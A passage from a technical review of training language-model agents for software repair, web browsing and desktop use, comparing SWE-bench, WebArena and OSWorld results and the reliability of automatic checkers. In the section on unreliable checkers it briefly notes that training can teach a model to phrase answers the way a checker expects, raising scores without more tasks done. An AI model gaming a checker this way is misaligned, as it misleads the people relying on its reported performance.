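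To measure the effect of the errors, Zhang and colleagues trained the 9B model by reinforcement learning on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. The model trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on a held-out part of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three training runs. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference. Bad tests therefore lower scores somewhat, but the effect is small compared with the gains from agentic training.

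### From 20% to more than 60%

Later models have surpassed the scores from 2024 and early 2025. Pan and colleagues' score with the verifier was the best result for a model with open weights in December 2024. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports single-attempt scores of 38.9% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 63.5% for one with 30 billion, both after imitation and reinforcement learning. A search procedure that uses more computation at test time raises the larger model's score to 71.2%.

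Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super has the highest score here among models released with an account of their training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.3% for the model, which has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. *SWE-TRACE* lists about the same score, 74.2%, for Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro, though in a different scaffold.

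*Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) started with a model that was already good, scoring 51.6%. Training raised its score to 59.3% when it reasoned before acting and to 61.7% when it did not.

The table gives scores for a single attempt on SWE-bench Verified. The figures for SWE-Lego, CoderForge and Scale-SWE come from Fu and colleagues' comparison, except the number of Scale-SWE trajectories, which comes from *Open-SWE-Traces*. A dash means the sources used here give no figure.

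| System | Base model | Teacher | Trajectories | Scaffold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, by Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | OpenHands | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym, by Jain and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,321 | Adapted from OpenHands | 7.0% | 34.4% |
| SWE-smith, by Yang, Lieret and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | SWE-agent | 6.8% | 40.2% |
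| SWE-Lego | Qwen3-32B | – | – | OpenHands | – | 52.6% |
| CoderForge | Qwen3-32B | – | – | OpenHands | – | 59.4% |
| *Open-SWE-Traces* | – | – | – | – | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 313,000 | – | – | 62.2% |
| OpenSWE, by Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | GLM-4.7 | About 13,000 | SWE-agent | – | 62.4% |
| *SWE-TRACE* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | – | mini-swe-agent | – | 63.5% |
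| Scale-SWE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | – | About 71,000 | OpenHands | 22.0% | 64.0% |
| OpenSWE, larger model | Qwen2.5-72B | GLM-4.7 | About 13,000 | SWE-agent | – | 66.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, by Singhal and colleagues | Nemotron 3.5 Super base | – | – | OpenHands | – | 74.3% |

Scale-SWE reports a gain of 42 points and *Open-SWE-Traces* a gain of 10, but the *Open-SWE-Traces* model started 30 points higher. The issues it still failed were presumably harder or, in some cases, had faulty tests, so the larger gain doesn't mean that Scale-SWE's data was four times as good.

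The rows are hard to compare, most obviously because the base models differ. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has fairly similar scores before agentic training, at 7.0% in OpenHands, 6.8% in SWE-agent and 9.0% in the mini-swe-agent tests listed in *SWE-TRACE*. But Fu and colleagues started from a version of Qwen2.5 without the additional training on code, and they don't report its score before agentic training.

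Limits on turns and context also affect the results. Fu and colleagues' much looser limits let their agents finish repairs that Pan and colleagues' limits would have cut off. Yang, Lieret and colleagues allowed 75 steps, and 31 of the roughly 200 issues that their model resolved took it 40 steps or more. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for software agents, reports that more than 95% of successful runs finish in fewer than 40 steps, but it allows only 50 steps per issue at test time, so that figure leaves out any successes that would have taken longer.

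Scores also depend on the scaffold. Fu and colleagues' 32B model scores 62.4% in SWE-agent and 59.8% in OpenHands. With 500 issues, the standard error of a score near 60% is about two points, so the differences among the systems between 61.7% and 64.0% are too small to rank them.

Comparisons within one group's experiments are more reliable. Fu and colleagues trained the same base models on the same teacher's attempts at two sets of tasks, OpenSWE and the older SWE-rebench. In SWE-agent, the 32B model scored 62.4% with OpenSWE and 50.2% with SWE-rebench, although OpenSWE also has more than twice as many tasks. The difference was much smaller for the 72B model, which scored 66.0% and 63.4%. Training on both sets raised the 72B model's score to 68.0%, but the 32B model scored 61.4%, slightly lower than with OpenSWE alone.

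### Returns to more trajectories

Pan and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of their 491 trajectories, and found steady improvement with no sign of levelling off. They also tried keeping only one success per task, which left 294 trajectories. The full set did better in the end, probably because it was larger, and they concluded that the number of attempts they could run limited their results more than the number of tasks did.

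Jain and colleagues extended the range to 3,200 trajectories. Their 14B model began to level off at about 800, while their 32B model kept improving, but more slowly. Yang, Lieret and colleagues' 32B model scored 28.2% with 500 trajectories and 40.2% with 5,016, or about 3.6 points per doubling if each doubling adds the same amount. Part of the increase probably comes from the change of teacher, because the 500 trajectories came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o and the 5,016 came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

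Fu and colleagues found a similar curve at higher scores. Their models improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training steps, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97, and had not levelled off by the end. Because the curve plots scores against training steps, it doesn't separate the effect of new trajectories from that of more passes over old ones. Fu and colleagues also argue that larger models benefit more from additional data, but their evidence is weak. In OpenHands, the 72B model led the 32B model by 5.2 points both early and late in training, and in SWE-agent its lead grew by only half a point.

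Scores show signs of levelling off in much larger runs. Pan and colleagues' 491 trajectories contained about 9 million tokens, whereas Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 33 billion tokens of mostly agentic data and, in a separate run, on 100 billion. Tripling the data raised the score from 57.1% to 59.7%, and the researchers describe the longer run as close to saturation.

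The choice of trajectories can matter as much as their number. Yang, Lieret and colleagues got better results from 700 trajectories when they drew them from more repositories, up to 100. Task difficulty made no clear difference. A small model scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% when trained on four sets of 500 trajectories, from the easiest set to the hardest. Training their 32B model on 700 more trajectories from a single project, the mathematics library SymPy, raised its score on later SymPy issues from 33.3% to 42.4%, a gain of about two issues out of 22.

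Researchers can also train on selected parts of trajectories. *SWE-Prime* (2026) computes the training loss only on chosen segments of successful attempts and compares this with training on all 32,161 successful attempts. According to its subtitle, the result is "Fewer Trajectories, Better Performance".

Singhal and colleagues also used trajectories in midtraining, a long phase between a model's general pretraining and its fine-tuning. Their midtraining data was mostly code repositories, pull requests and build logs, with agent trajectories making up 10%. In a test with 100 billion tokens of midtraining, followed by the same full fine-tuning, Lightning scored 63.5% with trajectories in the mixture, 60.5% without them, and 59.7% with no midtraining. Most of the benefit on this benchmark therefore came from the trajectories, even though every version was later fine-tuned on many more of them.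 For the much stronger Super model, 280 billion tokens of midtraining added only 1.4 points.

### Terminal tasks

Terminal-Bench tests agents on a wider range of work in a command-line terminal. Singhal and colleagues used version 2.0 alongside SWE-bench Verified, so their results can show whether the same training helps with both. The table shows Lightning's scores after the shorter and longer fine-tuning runs.

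| Midtraining | Verified, 33B → 100B tokens | Terminal-Bench, 33B → 100B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% → 59.7% | 22.1% → 22.9% |
| Without agent trajectories | 56.1% → 60.5% | 19.8% → 18.5% |
| With agent trajectories | 57.9% → 63.5% | 20.1% → 25.1% |

More fine-tuning improved software repair in all three cases, but it clearly improved terminal work only for the model whose midtraining also included trajectories. That model finished 6.6 points ahead of the one midtrained without them. The evidence is weak because Terminal-Bench is small (version 2.1 has 89 tasks) and the researchers describe its results as noisy. When they extended midtraining to 500 billion tokens, the score rose from 22.6% to a peak of 24.9%, then ended at 23.6%.

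After full fine-tuning, Lightning without midtraining solved 44.9% of the terminal tasks at least once in eight attempts, about twice its average for a single attempt. As with software repair, a single attempt misses many tasks the model can solve. Every model in this comparison had already been fine-tuned on at least 33 billion tokens, so the scores show the effect of additional training but not the size of the initial gain on terminal tasks.

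## How does training work for web browsing and computer use?

Agents that browse the web or operate a desktop have to find the right button or field on pages and screens meant for people, while software engineering agents read and write text. Training raises the scores of web and desktop agents a great deal. For example, one model with 32 billion parameters rose from 3.9% to 34.8% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. These gains are harder to interpret than gains in software engineering, where test suites check the work, because websites change and the automatic checkers sometimes reject correct work.

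### What the agent sees and does

Suppose an agent has to change the price of a jacket on the administration pages of an online shop. In *Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025), the agent receives each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the links, buttons and fields that browsers also provide to screen readers. Every element has an identifier, so the agent can act on it without having to locate it on a screen. The agent might write `click('12')` to open the product, `fill('31', '49.00')` to enter the price and another click to save it. It finishes by sending a message to the user.

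Gandhi and Neubig tested their agent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on five self-hosted websites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a copy of the coding platform GitLab, and a map. Programs check the agent's answer, the address of the page it reached or the state of the site.

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave its models only screenshots as input. To change a price, such an agent would click on the price field at coordinates such as x=1210, y=364, press Ctrl+A to select the old price and type the new one. It ends the task with a special action that declares success or failure. The main benchmark for these agents is OSWorld. Each task starts from a saved state of a virtual machine, with certain files and windows open, and a script checks the machine's final state (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). The original benchmark had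 369 tasks. In a later version, OSWorld-Verified, the developers fixed tasks that had outdated software, faulty checks or ambiguous instructions.

Screenshots take up a lot of a model's context, so the agent keeps only the latest ones and a text summary of earlier steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues keep three screenshots, since keeping five added about 3,000 tokens and barely improved the score. Xue, Peng and colleagues keep five in *EvoCUA* (2026). They also split each training trajectory into single steps with the same limited view, because the agent never sees the whole attempt at once at test time.

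The actions available to an agent can matter as much as what it sees on the screen. Xue and colleagues found that some spreadsheet tasks were practically impossible without a triple click or a way to hold down Shift while clicking. They split each key press into two actions, pressing and releasing, so the agent could hold a key. The revised set of actions accounts for 4.8 of the 15.7 points that their 32-billion-parameter model gained on OSWorld-Verified.

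### Finding the target and choosing the next step

Grounding is the ability to find the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. Grounding tests such as OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro give the model a screenshot and an instruction that describes the target, and the model has to return the target's location. OSWorld-G has 564 such examples, and ScreenSpot-Pro uses high-resolution screens from professional software. In a full task, the agent isn't told each target and has to work out the steps, such as opening a product's page to find its price or saving a change before leaving the page.

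Good grounding isn't enough to complete tasks. On the grounding benchmark OSWorld-G, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores 46.5%, and a smaller model that Wang, Wang and colleagues trained from Qwen2-VL-7B scores 45.7%. But the smaller model completes 23.0% of OSWorld's tasks, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B completes 3.9%. The two largest OpenCUA models also score nearly the same on OSWorld-G (59.6% and 59.2%) but complete 34.8% and 45.0% of OSWorld's tasks, respectively.

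Training can improve task performance while grounding gets worse. A 32-billion-parameter model from Xue and colleagues rose from 41.0% to 56.7% on OSWorld-Verified, but its score on the grounding benchmark ScreenSpot-Pro fell from 57.1% to 49.8%, and its score on OSWorld-G, another grounding benchmark, barely changed. They attribute the fall to general training data that lacked the written reasoning the base model was trained with. Training can also improve both. OpenCUA-32B scored 13 points higher than its base model on OSWorld-G, so better grounding may explain part of its large gain on full tasks.

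Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested the models one step at a time. They set aside 100 recordings of people working in Windows and macOS, showed the models each step, and compared the action each model chose next with a list of acceptable ones. The table compares two Qwen2.5-VL models with the OpenCUA models trained from them.

| Correct actions, before → after | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and other actions at a location | 50.7% → 79.0% | 66.6% → 81.9% |
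| Typing and key presses | 40.8% → 62.0% | 47.2% → 66.1% |
| Ending the task | 3.1% → 44.3% | 41.5% → 55.7% |
| All actions | 48.0% → 75.2% | 64.8% → 79.1% |

A click can be wrong because the agent chose a bad target or because it missed a good one, so the first row measures both decision-making and grounding, the ability to locate a target on the screen. Typing and ending the task depend much less on grounding, and accuracy on these actions also improved. The trained models have an advantage in this test because its recordings come from the same collection as their training data and use the same action format.

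A modest improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the share of tasks an agent completes. If an agent had to get ten steps in a row right and could not correct its mistakes, it would finish 1.3% of its tasks at 64.8% accuracy per step and 9.6% at 79.1%.

Failures on full tasks also suggest that poor decisions are a bigger problem than inaccurate clicking. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) diagnosed 122 failures on five web and desktop benchmarks in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. Errors in planning and in checking the result outnumbered errors in carrying out an action, such as missed clicks.

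### Where the trajectories come from

Office workers rarely leave a record of their clicks, whereas programmers leave a public record of their work in code repositories. Wang, Wang and colleagues therefore paid people to carry out tasks on their own computers while a program recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard. The published collection has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each, from more than 140 applications and 190 websites. Software merges thousands of small mouse movements and key presses into actions such as a drag or a typed phrase. It pairs each click with a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already resting on the button would reveal where to click.

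These recordings show what people did but not why, so a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later added its reasoning to each step of the human demonstrations. It could see the correct action when it wrote each thought. It also compared the screens before and after each action to find mistakes. Training skips the mistaken steps, but the thoughts at later steps can refer to them, so the model being trained still sees examples of recovering from mistakes.

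The added reasoning makes a large difference. Training on about 27,000 recordings without it gave a success rate of 4.4% on OSWorld, while the full recipe gave 18.5%, although that recipe also changed the history and the mixture of data. In a narrower comparison, training on 17,000 recordings gave 11.5% with short thoughts and 15.3% with longer ones that reflect on errors. Writing out the reasoning matters less at test time. The model that scored 18.5% still scored 16.9% when it wrote only a brief description of each action.

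Tutorials are a cheaper starting point. An agent produced the 10,398 web trajectories in the AgentTrek dataset by following online tutorials, according to a comparison of datasets by Wang, Wang and colleagues. However, general instructions may be a poor substitute for experience with a particular site. Gandhi and Neubig cite a 6% success rate on WebArena for an earlier model trained on demonstrations generated from how-to articles, compared with 16% for one trained on direct exploration of the sites.

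An agent can explore first and have its actions labeled with a task afterward. In NNetNav, a model explores a website with general instructions, such as to behave like a certain kind of user. Another model then reads the trajectory and describes the task it accomplished. Each attempt starts from scratch, so many cover the same easily found pages.

Go-Browse keeps a map of the pages it has found and starts new attempts from them. At each page, agents look around and propose tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tries each task up to three times, and GPT-4o judges whether it succeeded. If it did, cheaper models attempt the task twice from that page and twice from the site's home page. Starting from the page helps most when the model is weak and the page is hard to reach, because the model can practise the task without first finding the page.

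Go-Browse collected 9,504 successful trajectories for about $976, or about ten cents each. The repair trajectories in OpenSWE cost over a thousand times as much. Go-Browse's trajectories are far shorter, averaging about four steps, and it uses a model's judgement in place of a tested software environment. Qwen2.5-7B, which Gandhi and Neubig later trained, produced 29.5% of the successful trajectories itself.

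Other systems use reinforcement learning. WebRL, an early example, generates new tasks during training from the agent's previous attempts. *WebAgent-R1* (2025) reports that imitation learning beforehand was critical to successful reinforcement learning. In its set-up, several agents can use the same web server at once, and *WEBSERV* (2025) warns that they may interfere with one another and make training unstable. If one agent deletes an order that another needs, the second agent fails even if it made no mistake. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) instead trains a language model on 4,800 trajectories from leading WebArena agents to simulate the site's responses.

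Xue and colleagues used a model to write practice tasks for desktops, each with a program that checks the result. The model runs the program and revises it until it works. A reference agent then attempts the task, and people inspect cases where the program and a separate judging model disagree widely. The model being trained first imitates about 1,000 good trajectories, then learns from tens of thousands of its own successful attempts.

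Xue and colleagues also train the model on its failures. They compare a failed attempt with a successful one and find the first step where the agent chose a different action in an equivalent situation. They train the model to prefer the better action at that step and, at the step after the mistake, to prefer stopping to reflect over carrying on. This is much more precise than giving every step of a failed attempt the same penalty. They also had to balance the number of examples of ending a task, because too many made the agent stop early and too few left it unable to stop.

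### Gains on WebArena and OSWorld

The scores below are for a single attempt at each task. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning over many turns. The system's OSWorld score comes from Xue and colleagues' comparison.

| System | Base model | Training data | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNetNav data, in Gandhi and Neubig's training run | Qwen2.5-7B | 45,000 steps | WebArena | 8.3% | 18.8% |
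| Go-Browse | Qwen2.5-7B | 39,000 steps | WebArena | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| OpenCUA-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | About 40,000 human recordings | OSWorld-Verified | 3.9% | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | More recordings and 8,000 attempts by OpenAI's o3 | OSWorld-Verified | 5.0% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-2 | – | – | OSWorld-Verified | – | 53.1% |
| EvoCUA-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Tens of thousands of its own successes, plus corrected failures | OSWorld-Verified | 30.6% | 46.1% |
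| EvoCUA-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | As for EvoCUA-8B | OSWorld-Verified | 41.0% | 56.7% |

As in software engineering, the models that gained the most started from very low scores. The newer Qwen3-VL models were already much better at computer use, and further training added about 15 points to each model's score. The EvoCUA comparison slightly understates the gain because the trained models had 50 steps per task and the base models had 100. Starting scores also vary with the test set-up. Xue and colleagues list 5.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, while Wang, Wang and colleagues list 3.9%.

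More data still helps, with diminishing returns. In a separate experiment on OpenCUA-72B, Xue and colleagues gained 2.6 points from 20,000 samples, 6.8 from 226,000 and 8.1 from a million. The whole project took more than a million hours of accelerator time across more than a thousand experiments, so an outsider could not afford to repeat it, though they could afford to repeat Go-Browse.

Changes to the scaffold can also raise scores without further training. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, had a model check the effect of each action and keep notes on its progress. This raised the score of a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters and no further training from 13.9% to 18.8% on a subset of 165 WebArena tasks. Some of the benefit of training may therefore come from habits that a scaffold could supply.

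Repeated attempts are a weaker guide to a model's unused ability here than in software repair. Wang, Wang and colleagues' Qwen2-VL-7B model solved 18.4% of OSWorld's tasks on a single attempt and 39.2% at least once in sixteen attempts (pass@16). When they removed the deliberate randomness from the model's choices, the figures were almost the same, at 20.1% and 38.6%. Small differences in the system date, the network or the speed of the machine were enough to change what the agent did, so a higher pass@16 partly reflects sixteen chances at a favourable environment.

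Xue and colleagues also compared their trained model with its base model over repeated attempts. The largest advantage they report is 4.9 points, at sixteen attempts. That is inconsistent with the 15.7-point gain on a single attempt unless the comparison used another version of the model, so we can't tell from it whether training mainly made existing abilities more reliable.

### OSWorld 2.0

By mid-2026 the original benchmark had become too easy for the best agents, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 longer tasks that June. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the rules in a PDF, gathering receipts from an email account and a bank, noticing a new message that changes the claim,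 and asking a simulated user about an inconsistency.

The checker looks at an average of 27 separate points in the final state of each task. Programs do most of the checking, and judgements by a language model make up 11.5% of the total score. *RSIAgent* (2026) sets out the two summary scores. If task i receives a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then

Partial = 100 · Σᵢ sᵢ / N

Full completion = 100 · (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

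An agent that scores 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0 on five tasks has a partial score of 60 but completes only one of them, or 20%. Real results show a similar gap. The table gives the scores at the benchmark's release, with up to 500 steps per task.

| Model | Actions per step | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76 |
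| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | $36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | One | 4.6% | 22.1% | $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | One | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 |

How the models compare depends on the score used. GPT-5.5 is level with Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit but completes fewer tasks. Letting Opus 4.7 send several actions at once raised its full completion rate by 4.3 points but left its partial score almost unchanged. These scores are for finished commercial and open models, so they don't show how much any particular training added.

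XLANG Lab found that the agents handled individual actions well. They failed because they forgot a condition, missed a message that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user or didn't check the result. The agents fully completed none of the tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes. Correcting earlier mistakes took up less than 7% of any agent's activity, although such mistakes caused many failures.

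Some agents also do much of their work without the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 used code, programming interfaces and files for 78% of its activity, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its work about equally between those methods and the graphical interface. A good score on OSWorld 2.0 can therefore come partly from programming skill.

The results in *RSIAgent* aren't directly comparable with those in the table because it uses the benchmark's 8 August 2026 release and only the 82 tasks that work offline.

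### Changing sites and unreliable checkers

Live websites are harder to keep constant than code repair tasks, which can use a frozen copy of a repository and its libraries. A site may move a button, require a new login or block automated visitors before the agent even starts. Dong and colleagues examined 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench, which uses the open web, and attributed five to broken tasks. In one, the agent was looking for a restaurant but met an error on one search engine and a CAPTCHA on another. If such obstacles become more common between two test dates, a trained model may appear to have learned nothing even if it has improved.

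Self-hosted sites remove this problem. Gan and colleagues, for example, reset the sites and restored the agent's logins before testing. But there are few such sites, and researchers often train and test on the same ones. Studies that use WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset of WebArena, commonly test on those tasks and train on the other 647, as *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* does. The test tasks are different but use the same shop and menus, so a trained agent may score higher simply because it has learned where to find that shop's sales reports.

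The results from Go-Browse suggest that familiarity with the training websites matters. Gandhi and Neubig collected their training data on WebArena's five sites, where their model scored 21.7% and GPT-4o mini scored 19.3%. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, their model scored 5.3% and GPT-4o mini scored 9.3%. Their main comparison omits the Qwen model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on WebArena carried over to the live websites.

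Some evidence suggests that training on one desktop operating system can improve performance on another. Wang, Wang and colleagues raised a model's score on OSWorld, which mainly uses Ubuntu, from 9.8% to 18.5% by adding 17,000 recordings from Windows and macOS and 3,000 from Ubuntu. It is unknown how much of the increase came from the added Ubuntu recordings.

Checkers also introduce errors. Of the 150 recorded failures that Dong and colleagues audited, 10.7% were successes that the checker had rejected and 4.7% came from broken tasks. WebArena's checkers wrongly rejected five of 23 runs. WorkArena's checkers, which inspect specific records in a business application, wrongly rejected none of 24. The samples are small, and an audit of failures can't find cases where a checker accepted bad work.

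If a checker misses a fifth of all successes both before and after training, a true rise in the success rate from 10% to 40% appears as a rise from 8% to 32%. The distortion is worse if training teaches the model to phrase its answers the way the checker expects, because the measured score can then rise even if the agent completes no more tasks.

Gan and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on WebArena-Lite in four set-ups and found that the automatic checker had understated the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Two of the set-ups differed only in the step limit. After human review, the agent had completed 58 tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 57 with a limit of 25. The checker had counted only 49 and 43, which made the higher limit appear to hurt performance.

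## Do the gains carry over to other kinds of task?

Training on agent trajectories helps most on held-in tests, which use the environments that supplied the trajectories. Scores on held-out tests, which use other environments, often rise too, but usually by less. Some of that rise may come from practice in following instructions rather than from the trajectories. Training on software repair doesn't seem to make models generally better at answering coding questions in a single reply.

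### General agent tuning

*AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on 1,866 trajectories from six environments, including a text game about household chores, an online shop and a database. GPT-4 produced most of the trajectories. The researchers mixed the trajectories with ordinary chatbot conversations at a ratio of one to four. They tested the models in the same six environments and in six others, including WebArena, simulated science experiments and a card game. They scaled the scores so that the average model in their comparison gets 1.

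Held-in scores rose about tenfold. The 70-billion-parameter model went from 0.27 to 2.55, close to GPT-4's 2.75. The researchers also trained the models on each kind of data separately, which gave these held-out scores:

| Training data | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Conversations only | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Trajectories only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

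In new environments, the two smaller models did as well after training on the conversations alone as on the mixture, so the trajectories added nothing. Training on the trajectories alone made these models much worse. Only the 70B model clearly benefited from training on both, and more than a third of its held-out gain came from MiniWoB++, a set of small browser tasks, where its score rose from 0.7% to 60.7%. The 13B model had scored 19.6% there before fine-tuning, so the 70B model's low starting score probably had a simple cause, such as the format of its answers.

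Zeng and colleagues similarly suggested that Llama 2 already had the abilities of an agent and that training activated them. They based this on the failures they examined. The untrained models often repeated themselves or wrote invalid actions, and training made these errors much rarer.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Agent-FLAN* that models trained on this kind of data learn format at the expense of reasoning. The trajectories followed a fixed template of thought, action and action input, with the input in JSON, a structured data format. During training, the loss on the template soon fell to 0.04 while the loss on the content was still 0.54. The researchers therefore rewrote 90% of the data as ordinary dialogue and moved the requests for structured output into the user's turns, which don't count toward the loss. They also gave reasoning more weight than the choice of tool and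 added examples where the right response was not to call a tool.

This raised the 7B model's held-out average from 27.2 to 41.7, compared with 38.2 for a re-run of AgentTuning on the same amount of data. Separating format from reasoning, together with the other changes, therefore added 3.5 points. More than half of the total gain came from T-Eval, a test of tool use, where the score rose from 27.4 to 66.0. But 93% of the training examples came from ToolBench, another collection of tool-use tasks, so T-Eval was not very different from the training data. On WebArena, the model completed only 4.7% of tasks, up from 1.2%.

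Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBank*, tried much more data, with 51,287 trajectories from 16 tasks. To avoid keeping only the easy cases, they showed GPT-4 its failed attempts along with the correct answer and had it try again. For some tasks they took the correct actions from existing solutions or found them by automatic search, and a model then wrote a thought to go with each action. They compared their models with the earlier ones on nine tasks from AgentBank and five new ones:

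| Training of Llama 2 | 7B, held-in | 7B, held-out | 13B, held-in | 13B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 6.2 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.7 |
| AgentTuning | 26.7 | 21.9 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| Agent-FLAN | 27.3 | 23.7 | – | – |
| AgentBank | 41.6 | 29.5 | 50.1 | 35.5 |

AgentBank has an advantage in the held-in columns because the other models had not trained on all nine tasks. On the held-out tasks, Vicuna-13B, which was tuned on general conversations but no agent trajectories, scored 25.6, higher than the 13B AgentTuning model. This again suggests that much of AgentTuning's held-out gain came from the conversations in its training data.

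Scores on held-out tasks kept rising as Song and colleagues added tasks and trajectories, but the gains shrank towards 50,000 trajectories, particularly for the 13B model. The newer base models, Mistral and Llama 3, gained less than Llama 2. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they found that trajectories alone improved held-out performance, perhaps because their trajectories were more varied. But without the general conversations, the 7B model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 48.3% to 23.1%, which is no better than guessing among four options.

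Training on written thoughts seems to help a model transfer to new tasks. When Song and colleagues removed the thoughts from the training data, the 7B model's score barely changed on held-in tasks, from 41.6 to 41.2, but fell from 29.5 to 22.8 on held-out tasks. This suggests that a model can learn which actions work in a familiar environment without learning the reasons for them, but that knowing the reasons helps it in unfamiliar environments.

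### Memorised environments

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) suspected that tuned agents were memorising pairs of observations and actions. They retrained Llama 3 on the Agent-FLAN data and tested it on ALFWorld, a household game included in that data, and on four environments outside it: BabyAI (following instructions in a simulated world), ScienceWorld (simple experiments in a simulated world), PDDL (planning problems) and Jericho (text adventures).

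| Success rate, 8B models | ALFWorld | BabyAI | ScienceWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, no added training | 22.4% | 45.5% | 7.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2% | 25.0% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentRefine | 44.8% | 37.5% | 14.4% | 16.6% | 10.0% |

The Agent-FLAN model scored three times as high as the untuned model on ALFWorld but lower on three of the other four tasks. In ScienceWorld, it tried to visit drawers and countertops that exist only in ALFWorld. Rewording ALFWorld's list of actions without changing its meaning also cut the model's success rate there from 67.2% to between 52.2% and 1.5%, depending on the wording.

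Fu, He and colleagues trained their own model on invented environments instead. They used GPT-4o to generate a setting and a task, then to write the turns of both a game master and a player who makes mistakes and corrects them. The training loss included the corrections but not the mistakes. This model did better than Agent-FLAN's in all four unfamiliar environments, and rewording the actions in ALFWorld did not lower its score. In a smaller run, removing the mistakes and corrections from the data left the ALFWorld score almost unchanged but lowered the PDDL score from 21.7% to 11.7%. Training on error correction therefore seems to carry over to other tasks better than training only on examples without mistakes.

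The comparison with Llama 3 Instruct is less fair because both tuned models started from the base version of Llama 3, without the extensive further training that Meta gave the Instruct version. Agent-FLAN's low scores may partly reflect that missing training rather than harm from the trajectories. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, AgentRefine's better trajectories did not make up for the missing training, and Llama 3 Instruct beat it in all four environments outside ALFWorld, with 42.2% against 17.7% on ScienceWorld.

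The official "unseen" tasks in ALFWorld belong to the same six types as the training tasks, so the label can mislead. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) reached 94.1% on these tasks with ordinary fine-tuning of a 7B model, compared with 89.6% for a hand-written expert program. They then trained models on only the easier types and tested them on the harder ones. Ministral 3-8B scored 98.6% on the easier types and 34.4% on the harder ones, where three other models scored between 1.6% and 23.0%.

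The 34.4% is still a gain, since Ministral solved none of the harder tasks before training. But Ferraz and colleagues raised the untrained model's score to 47.5% by putting two recorded attempts at similar tasks in its prompt. The fine-tuned model reached 67.2% with the same help, and a version that had also trained with such examples in its prompt reached 88.5%. An agent that fails on a new type of task may therefore need only a relevant example, and its score without one can be far below what it could achieve with one.

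### Issue-fixing agents on other Django tasks

Gains should carry over more easily to a closely related task than to a new environment. Shibaev and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, tested seven publicly released models whose developers had trained them to fix issues. They used the codebase of Django, the project that supplies nearly half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. If training had made the models better at working with codebases in general, they should also do better at other tasks in Django's.

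The researchers froze Django at version 4.0.4 and built three tests from 359 of its methods (functions that belong to a class):

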